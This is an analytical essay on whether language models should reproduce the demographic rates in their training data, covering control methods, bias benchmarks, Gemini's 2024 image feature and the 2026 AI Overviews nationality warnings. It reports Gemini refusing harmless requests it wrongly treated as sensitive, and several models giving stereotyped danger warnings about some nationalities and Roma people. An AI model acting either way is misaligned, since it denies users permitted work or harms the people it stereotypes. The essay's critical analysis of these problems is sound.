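Alex Madva, in *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, points out that people need to know about stereotypes to recognise when someone is suffering because of one. Madva proposes keeping the knowledge but stopping it from coming to mind when it isn't relevant. The equivalent for a language model would be to report the share of engineers who are women without using that figure to judge an applicant. Researchers can test whether a model is able to do this.

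These arguments apply directly to models that make or inform decisions about real people, such as which applicants to interview. They apply less directly to fiction, because a story about an invented male engineer doesn't misjudge any actual engineer. An objection to a skewed set of stories has to rest on how the stories affect readers or how they represent women as a group.

### A goal, a minimum or a diagnostic

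The arguments support different conclusions depending on how developers use matching. If matching is a goal, every departure from the reference is a fault. If it is a minimum, a model may improve on a skew or an error rate in the reference but must not make it worse. If it is a diagnostic, the developer looks for the cause of a departure and then decides whether to correct the departure.

| Argument | Matching as a goal | Matching as a minimum | Matching as a diagnostic |
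|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the developer's views out | Weak support, since choosing the data also involves views | Some support, since it rules out added skew | Strong support |
| People can check it without agreeing on an ideal | No support, since a measurable target may be the wrong one | Some support, once people agree on a reference | Strong support |
| It suits simulation, forecasting and medicine | Strong support, if the reference is the relevant population | Too weak, since these uses need accuracy in both directions | Some support |
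| It carries society's range of views | Support for simulated surveys, but not for advice | Little support | Support for finding missing groups |
| A corpus is neither the world nor a considered judgement | Objection to matching the corpus | Objection if the corpus is already badly skewed | No objection |
| Facts alone don't show what should be done | Objection, unless the purpose supplies a reason | The same objection | No objection |
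| A matched rate can wrong someone or preserve an injustice | Strong objection | Shows that the minimum isn't enough | No objection, if people also check for other harms |

Matching works best as a diagnostic, because that use doesn't assume the data is right. If women are 25% of the engineers in comparable training passages and 10% in a model's stories, the developer has a reason to examine the decoding rule and the reward model, whatever the ideal share is. A close match is less informative, because the corpus may have been skewed to begin with, or two errors in training may have cancelled out.

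Matching the data has some appeal as a minimum standard, since people who disagree about the ideal may still agree that a model shouldn't exaggerate a stereotype. But a model that shifts towards women in every occupation can meet this standard in male-dominated occupations, where the shift weakens the skew, and fail it in female-dominated ones, where the shift strengthens it. The standard also doesn't limit how far a model can correct a skew.

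For factual claims, matching the source can conflict with the minimum requirement that a model not make things worse. The corpus of lunches contains no false statements, yet a calibrated model that matches the source as well as this corpus allows must state falsehoods about a fifth of the time.

Matching is the right goal for a narrower set of tasks, in which the user wants to learn about a population or simulate it. The user's purpose in these tasks gives a reason to match the statistics, which the statistics alone do not provide. It also determines what the model should match, which will usually be a group such as voters, patients or workers rather than the training corpus.

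### When a departure is justified

Matching the data is most clearly misaligned when the data is false. Even if most passages about broken mirrors mention bad luck, an assistant should answer that breaking one doesn't cause it. If it can't tell whether a claim is true, it should express its doubt or not answer, even though people rarely write "I don't know" online. But a model that simulates a survey should reproduce the respondents' superstitions, and a character in a novel can believe anything, because the model isn't presenting those claims as its own answers to factual questions.

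A model that informs decisions about individuals should rely on evidence about each person where it can. Suppose 70% of past applicants from one school did well in a job and 50% from another did. Rejecting everyone from the second school would be unfair to the half who would have done well, even if the rates are accurate. Matching the group rates exactly wouldn't guarantee fairness either, because errors can still affect one group much more than the other, as with the two groups of defendants.

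Medicine is different because the patient usually benefits from an accurate estimate. A doctor who knows that a disease is more common in one group may test its members earlier, with little harm to those who are healthy. But that difference in rates would be a bad reason to dismiss the symptoms of a patient from another group. Departing from group rates is therefore easier to justify when the person harmed by an error gains nothing from the generalisation.

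The question is harder when a prompt leaves a detail such as gender unspecified. Someone who asks for a story about a surgeon hasn't asked for a sample of the workforce, and there is no correct share of women. A developer may reasonably prefer a more even mix than the corpus has, particularly in a product that writes millions of stories for children. But this justifies aiming for a chosen mix, not every departure from the data. In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, 78% of the engineers Gemini generated were women, compared with 15% of engineers in the workforce. A preference for balance can't justify that figure, which is almost as far from an even split as the workforce is.

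A user's request can determine whether a model should match the data. A sociologist who asks for a realistic sample of American construction workers should get mostly men, and a teacher who asks for equal numbers of men and women in a worksheet should get equal numbers. Neither request harms anyone else. But an employer who asks a model to rank applicants by how often people of their race have succeeded in the past is asking for something that harms applicants, so the request isn't enough to justify the ranking.

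## Methods, tests and rules for departing from the data

A developer who wants half the surgeons in a model's stories to be women has to reach that share across thousands of requests, even though the model writes each story without access to the others. The developer also has to stop the model from applying the target where it doesn't belong, such as in a picture of a London operating theatre in 1850. Researchers have made progress on controlling the rate. Determining when to apply the target is harder, and Google's image generator publicly got this wrong in 2024.

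### Fixing a rate and changing little else

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat the target as a mathematical constraint. Let a(x) be the probability that the original model gives to a text x, and let φ(x) be 1 if the text is a biography of a woman and 0 if it is a biography of a man. Among all the distributions in which half of the biographies are of women, they look for the one closest to the original:

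minimise Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / a(x)], subject to Σ p(x) φ(x) = 0.5

The sum to minimise is the KL divergence from the original model. The solution has the same form as the one for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

p(x) ∝ a(x) × exp(λ φ(x))

Here the developer chooses the share of women, which determines λ, whereas in reinforcement learning the developer sets the rewards and the share follows from them. If women were originally 25% of the subjects and the target is 50%, exp(λ) is 3, so every biography of a woman becomes three times as likely relative to every biography of a man.

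The formula scores whole texts, so it can't be used directly to choose the next word. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a new model to imitate it. They started from a version of GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia biographies. About 7% of the biographies it generated were about women. Training raised this share to about 37%, still well short of 50%.

Changing the model as little as possible also preserves the other patterns in its output. Suppose 40% of the women in the original biographies are artists, compared with 10% of the men. Those two figures stay the same, so raising women's share of the biographies from 10% to 50% raises the share of artists from 13% to 25%. Any stereotype in how the model describes women also stays, and readers will see it more often because more of the biographies are about women.

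Meeting a single overall target also means multiplying the odds that a person is a woman by the same number in every job, which increases the skew in jobs that are already mostly female. If a model writes equally often about two jobs, and women are 10% of the people in one and 60% in the other, reaching 50% overall raises those shares to 21% and 79%. Setting a separate constraint for each job avoids this, but someone then has to choose a target for each one.

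### Training towards real or even shares

In their work on KL-optimised fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues set a separate target for each of 39 occupations in Britain and the United States. The gender target was either the official share or an even split.

The researchers gave the model a special marker for each gender, to go before the answer. One part of the training moves the probability of each marker towards the target share. The other part, a form of preference training called KTO, rewards text that fits its marker and penalises text that doesn't. For each request, the software picks a marker at random according to the model's probabilities, and the model writes the answer that follows it.

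The researchers tested four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 differently worded prompts per occupation. These are the average distances from the target share for Qwen2.5-7B on US occupations:

| Method | Target: workforce share | Target: even split |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.0 points | 30.6 points |
| Stating the target in the prompt | 23.1 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions | 24.7 | 5.1 |
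| Preference training (DPO) | 17.7 | 50.0 |
| KL-optimised fine-tuning | 8.6 | 6.1 |

Stating the target made this model worse, unlike the largest model tested by Ganguli and colleagues, which could turn stated percentages into matching probabilities.

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its error of 50 points is the worst possible score for an even target, which means the model gave only one gender for each occupation. This happened with all four models and in both countries. DPO seems to do better when the target is the actual workforce, but always choosing the majority gender adds little error when the minority is small. In an occupation that is 96% male, a model that produces only men is off by 4 points. Women make up 21% of US software developers, but only 8% of those in the model's answers before DPO and 0% after.

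The mathematics of DPO predicts this collapse for uneven targets. If a share s of the pairs prefers the male answer, the best solution is:

new odds of a man = old odds × [s / (1 − s)]^(1/β)

At s = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 4,800, so the developer who wanted 70% men gets almost only men. But at s = 0.5 the factor is 1 and the odds shouldn't change. The collapse under an even target must therefore come from the training process, as it probably did when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for writing "1" and "2".

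Ordinary fine-tuning on examples did surprisingly well, beating the KL-optimised method in four of the eight comparisons with an even gender target, though in only one of the eight that used real shares. The results for even targets are roughly what one would expect from cross-entropy training.

The method didn't work for gender in stories. When Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for a day in the life of a worker, the gender shares were 26 points from the US workforce and 38 from an even split, the same as without the extra training. No other method gave a reliable improvement either. The researchers suspect that links between gender and jobs are harder to override in longer texts. But they did get closer to an even mix of positive, negative and neutral stories in all four models, so length alone doesn't explain the failure on gender.

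Scores on general ability tests barely changed. One of these tests, MMLU, couldn't have shown much of a drop, because the model scored about 27% both before and after, and guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

Instead of training the model, a developer could use software to add "female" to half of the requests for a surgeon and "male" to the rest, much as Che and colleagues drew a character's gender at random before the model wrote the story. This should produce any share the developer wants, but it would also add "female" to half of the requests for a surgeon in 1850, when nearly all surgeons were men.

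### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added a feature to its Gemini app in February 2024 that generated images of people, and paused it about three weeks later. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity.

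According to Raghavan, the tuning failed to account for requests that clearly shouldn't produce a range. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan thought a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture of what it describes. Google therefore meant to show a range of people only for some prompts, but its tuning applied the range too broadly. A range is reasonable for a person walking a dog, who could be almost anyone, but less so for a historical scene, where there is a record of who was present.

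Raghavan didn't give a target mix for the dog walkers or say whether the tuning had changed the image model or only the requests it received, which makes the rest of the policy harder to judge. Auditors could easily miss the refusals. If a generator refuses half of the requests for one group and draws the rest correctly, counting the finished pictures won't reveal the refusals.

Gemini began generating images of people again in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* listed technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clear product principles and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It gave no figures on how often different groups appear, so outsiders could not tell from it whether Google had changed the usual mix of groups or only the exceptions to that mix.

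### Warnings that depended on nationality

Google had nearly the opposite problem in August 2026, when its AI Overviews feature, which puts a written answer above ordinary search results, treated people differently where it should have treated them alike. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) report that when they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the answer included advice to leave the area or call the emergency services.

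*Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026), published by Euronews, reported the wider pattern. A search about a Briton produced a suggestion to make tea, while one about an Algerian asked whether the user felt in danger and gave phone numbers for the police. Hajdari dates the users' tests from 23 August, but they had begun by 20 August, when Tangermann and Christian published theirs and Google replied on X. Google agreed that the results were not what they should be and, in the fuller reply quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, added that the inconsistent warnings "aren't unique to any one group."

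Google's AI Overview gave varying answers. Mitra (2026), who studies information retrieval, reports in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* that the search produced a warning for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". Mitra noted that other users had reported warnings about other religions, and suggested that location, timing and random sampling could explain the differences. A search about a Haitian produced a reply that nationality made no difference.

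By 26 August, the same searches led to generic replies or requests for more context, but the fix may have been incomplete. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026), a Russian tabloid article, reported on 2 October that the advice again depended on nationality. The advice suggested a pleasant time for a Belarusian and the police for an Avar, a member of an ethnic group from the Caucasus. This was only one outlet's test, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem was by then.

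Other companies' models had this problem too. Hajdari describes a test by the French technology site *Next* in which Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all gave more favourable answers about Western nationalities than about several African ones. All three also flagged Roma people as dangerous.

Hajdari attributes the answers to stereotypes that recur in the models' training text. This is plausible, but nobody compared the answers with that text, so it isn't clear whether the models reflected the stereotypes or amplified them. Users also tend to share the worst answers they find, so screenshots are a poor guide to how often the warnings appeared.

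Accurate crime statistics wouldn't have justified the answers either. Suppose that one in 100,000 meetings with a member of one group ends in an assault, and two in 100,000 with a member of another. The risk is twice as high with the second group, but 99.998% of those meetings still end without an assault. A difference of 0.001 percentage points is too small to justify suggesting tea in one case and the police in the other. If the words "I'm alone with" suggest that the user is afraid, that is a reason to offer help whatever nationality follows them.

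### What the US government asks for

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

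The order cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, which closely resembles the Gemini episode. In such cases, a historically accurate picture also matches the base rates. Every recognised pope, for example, has been a man.

Historical accuracy conflicts with matching the training data when most texts about an event repeat a legend, as with the superstition about broken mirrors. Historical accuracy also has little bearing on an invented engineer in a story set today, and the order doesn't specify a corpus, a population or a rate to match.

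The order comes closest to a rule about rates in its definition of "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs." That phrase might cover a developer who raises women's share of fictional engineers from 25% to 50%, but it appears in the order's statement of purpose, not in the two principles. The neutrality principle also exempts judgements that users can readily see, so a developer who published the 50% target would have a fair argument that it complies. It is uncertain whether an agency would consider the target ideological at all.

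The guidance that followed in December 2025 did not settle this. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, such as the instructions built into the system or the results of bias tests. Vought, the director of the White House budget office, repeated the neutrality principle but left out the order's words "such as DEI".

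The guidance contains no test of base rates. Its example of a bias test gives a model pairs of prompts on political topics, which would show whether the model treats two sides alike. A model could pass this test and still portray every nurse as a woman. Agencies also only have to apply the guidance to image generators "where practicable", although the order's best-known example is about images.

*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) objects that vendors evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter AI policy, also argues that language models can't determine what is factual because they simply reflect patterns in their training data. That goes too far, since post-training has made models more truthful on questions where the training text contains popular misconceptions. The objection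 to self-evaluation is stronger, because a vendor can choose the tests on which its model looks neutral, and an agency that sees only those results is unlikely to notice.

### Who is likely to be picked, and who should be

In November 2026, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Amazon published a more direct test, *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. They wrote 697 scenarios about two people with identical qualifications. One belongs to a privileged group, usually White men, and the other to a group that faces documented discrimination, such as Black working-class women. The scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation.

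Each model got every scenario in two versions. One asked what was likely to happen, for instance which candidate an employer would probably pick, and the other asked what should happen. Another model classified each answer as favouring one person or treating both equally, and a human annotator agreed with it 98.8% of the time. The main score is:

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

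A model scores 1 if it always predicts unequal outcomes and always recommends equal ones. Averaged over the six areas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55, Claude Opus 4.6 +0.52, Mistral Large 3 +0.42, Qwen3-32B +0.06 and GPT-5.5 −0.14. These aren't the newest models. Claude Opus 4.8, which classified the answers, is a later version than either Claude model tested.

GPT-5.5's negative score makes it look worse than it is, because the score depends on an instruction in some of the questions. The model predicted equal outcomes in nearly every scenario, including all of those about hiring. But the "should" version of the hiring and housing questions ended with an instruction to select one candidate, and GPT-5.5 often did. When Bhargava and colleagues removed the instruction, its score rose to +0.02. The model seems to give equal answers whether it is asked what would happen or what should happen,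 which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how employers behave.

Scores depended heavily on the wording of the question. In a simplified version of the test, removing the word "likely" cut the score of another model, GPT-OSS 120B, from 0.51 to 0.06, even though the prompt still contained "in the real world". Removing "should" changed scores by less than 0.03, probably because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision maker. Adding names to the candidates lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's separation in hiring to −0.08.

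When forced to choose, all six models tended to pick the person listed first, who in the main test was always the privileged one. This made Claude Sonnet 4.6 appear to favour privileged candidates in hiring. On a scale from −1 to 1, its preference for the first position was 0.80, while its preference between the groups was −0.11, a slight lean towards the disadvantaged candidate. When the researchers averaged over both orders, all six models leaned towards the disadvantaged candidate in hiring. The separation scores were less sensitive to order, and reversing it left the ranking of the models unchanged.

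### What the separation score leaves out

Bhargava and colleagues take equal treatment as the standard for how a model should behave, following US discrimination law and earlier studies that sent employers matched applications. They acknowledge that this standard is contested, because supporters of affirmative action may think a disadvantaged candidate should win a tie. They argue that the separation score is meaningful on either view.

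That is doubtful, because the score counts only whether an answer is equal. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that an employer would pick the privileged candidate but recommended the other one. The model clearly distinguished the two questions, as a supporter of affirmative action might want. But neither answer was equal, so the example adds nothing to the model's separation, and a model that always answered this way would score zero.

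The score also doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. In education, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-32B mostly predicted that the disadvantaged person would do better. These predictions count in the models' favour as much as predictions in the direction of the documented discrimination. The score doesn't penalise exaggeration either. If employers would pick the privileged candidate in 60 of 100 such cases, a model that predicts this outcome in all 100 treats the question as one about the world but amplifies the skew, and it still gets full credit for its descriptive answers.

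### Questions with a known difference

Another part of the problem is knowing when groups really do differ. *Fairness through difference awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) used 16,000 questions in eight scenarios to test whether ten models distinguish between groups when the facts or the context call for it.

Descriptive questions have factual answers. For example, the US military draft law applies to men but not to women, so a model that treats them alike gets the law wrong. Other questions are normative, such as whether calling Muslims terrorists is more harmful than calling girls terrorists. Wang and colleagues separate both kinds from tests of association, which measure whether a model links a group with a trait. They found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire by making models ignore differences that matter.

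Unlike with the separation score, a model can't do well on this test by naming just any difference, because a descriptive question about the draft has a correct answer. However, Wang and colleagues used separate sets of questions for facts and values, so a model's results may differ between the sets because of their subject matter. Bhargava and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the scenario the same.

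Both tests measure part of the ability to tell when a user wants reflection. The prompt in the separation test states the purpose explicitly, and GPT-OSS 120B did worse without the word "likely", which suggests that it depended heavily on that cue. Ordinary requests rarely include such a cue. People who ask for a picture of Vikings, for example, don't usually say that it should be descriptive, and Gemini failed on requests of this kind.

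Neither test measures rates over many outputs either. A fuller test would keep the subject the same, change the purpose, and repeat each request a few hundred times:

| Request | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|
| Invent a realistic sample of US engineers | The workforce |
| Write a worksheet with equal numbers of male and female engineers | An even split |
| Draw the engineers at a particular railway works in 1850 | The historical record |
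| Write a story about an engineer | The developer's published target, if there is one |
| Decide which of two equally qualified engineers to interview | The same decision with the genders swapped |

A model that always produced the same share of women, whether half or their share of the workforce, would fail on at least one of these requests.
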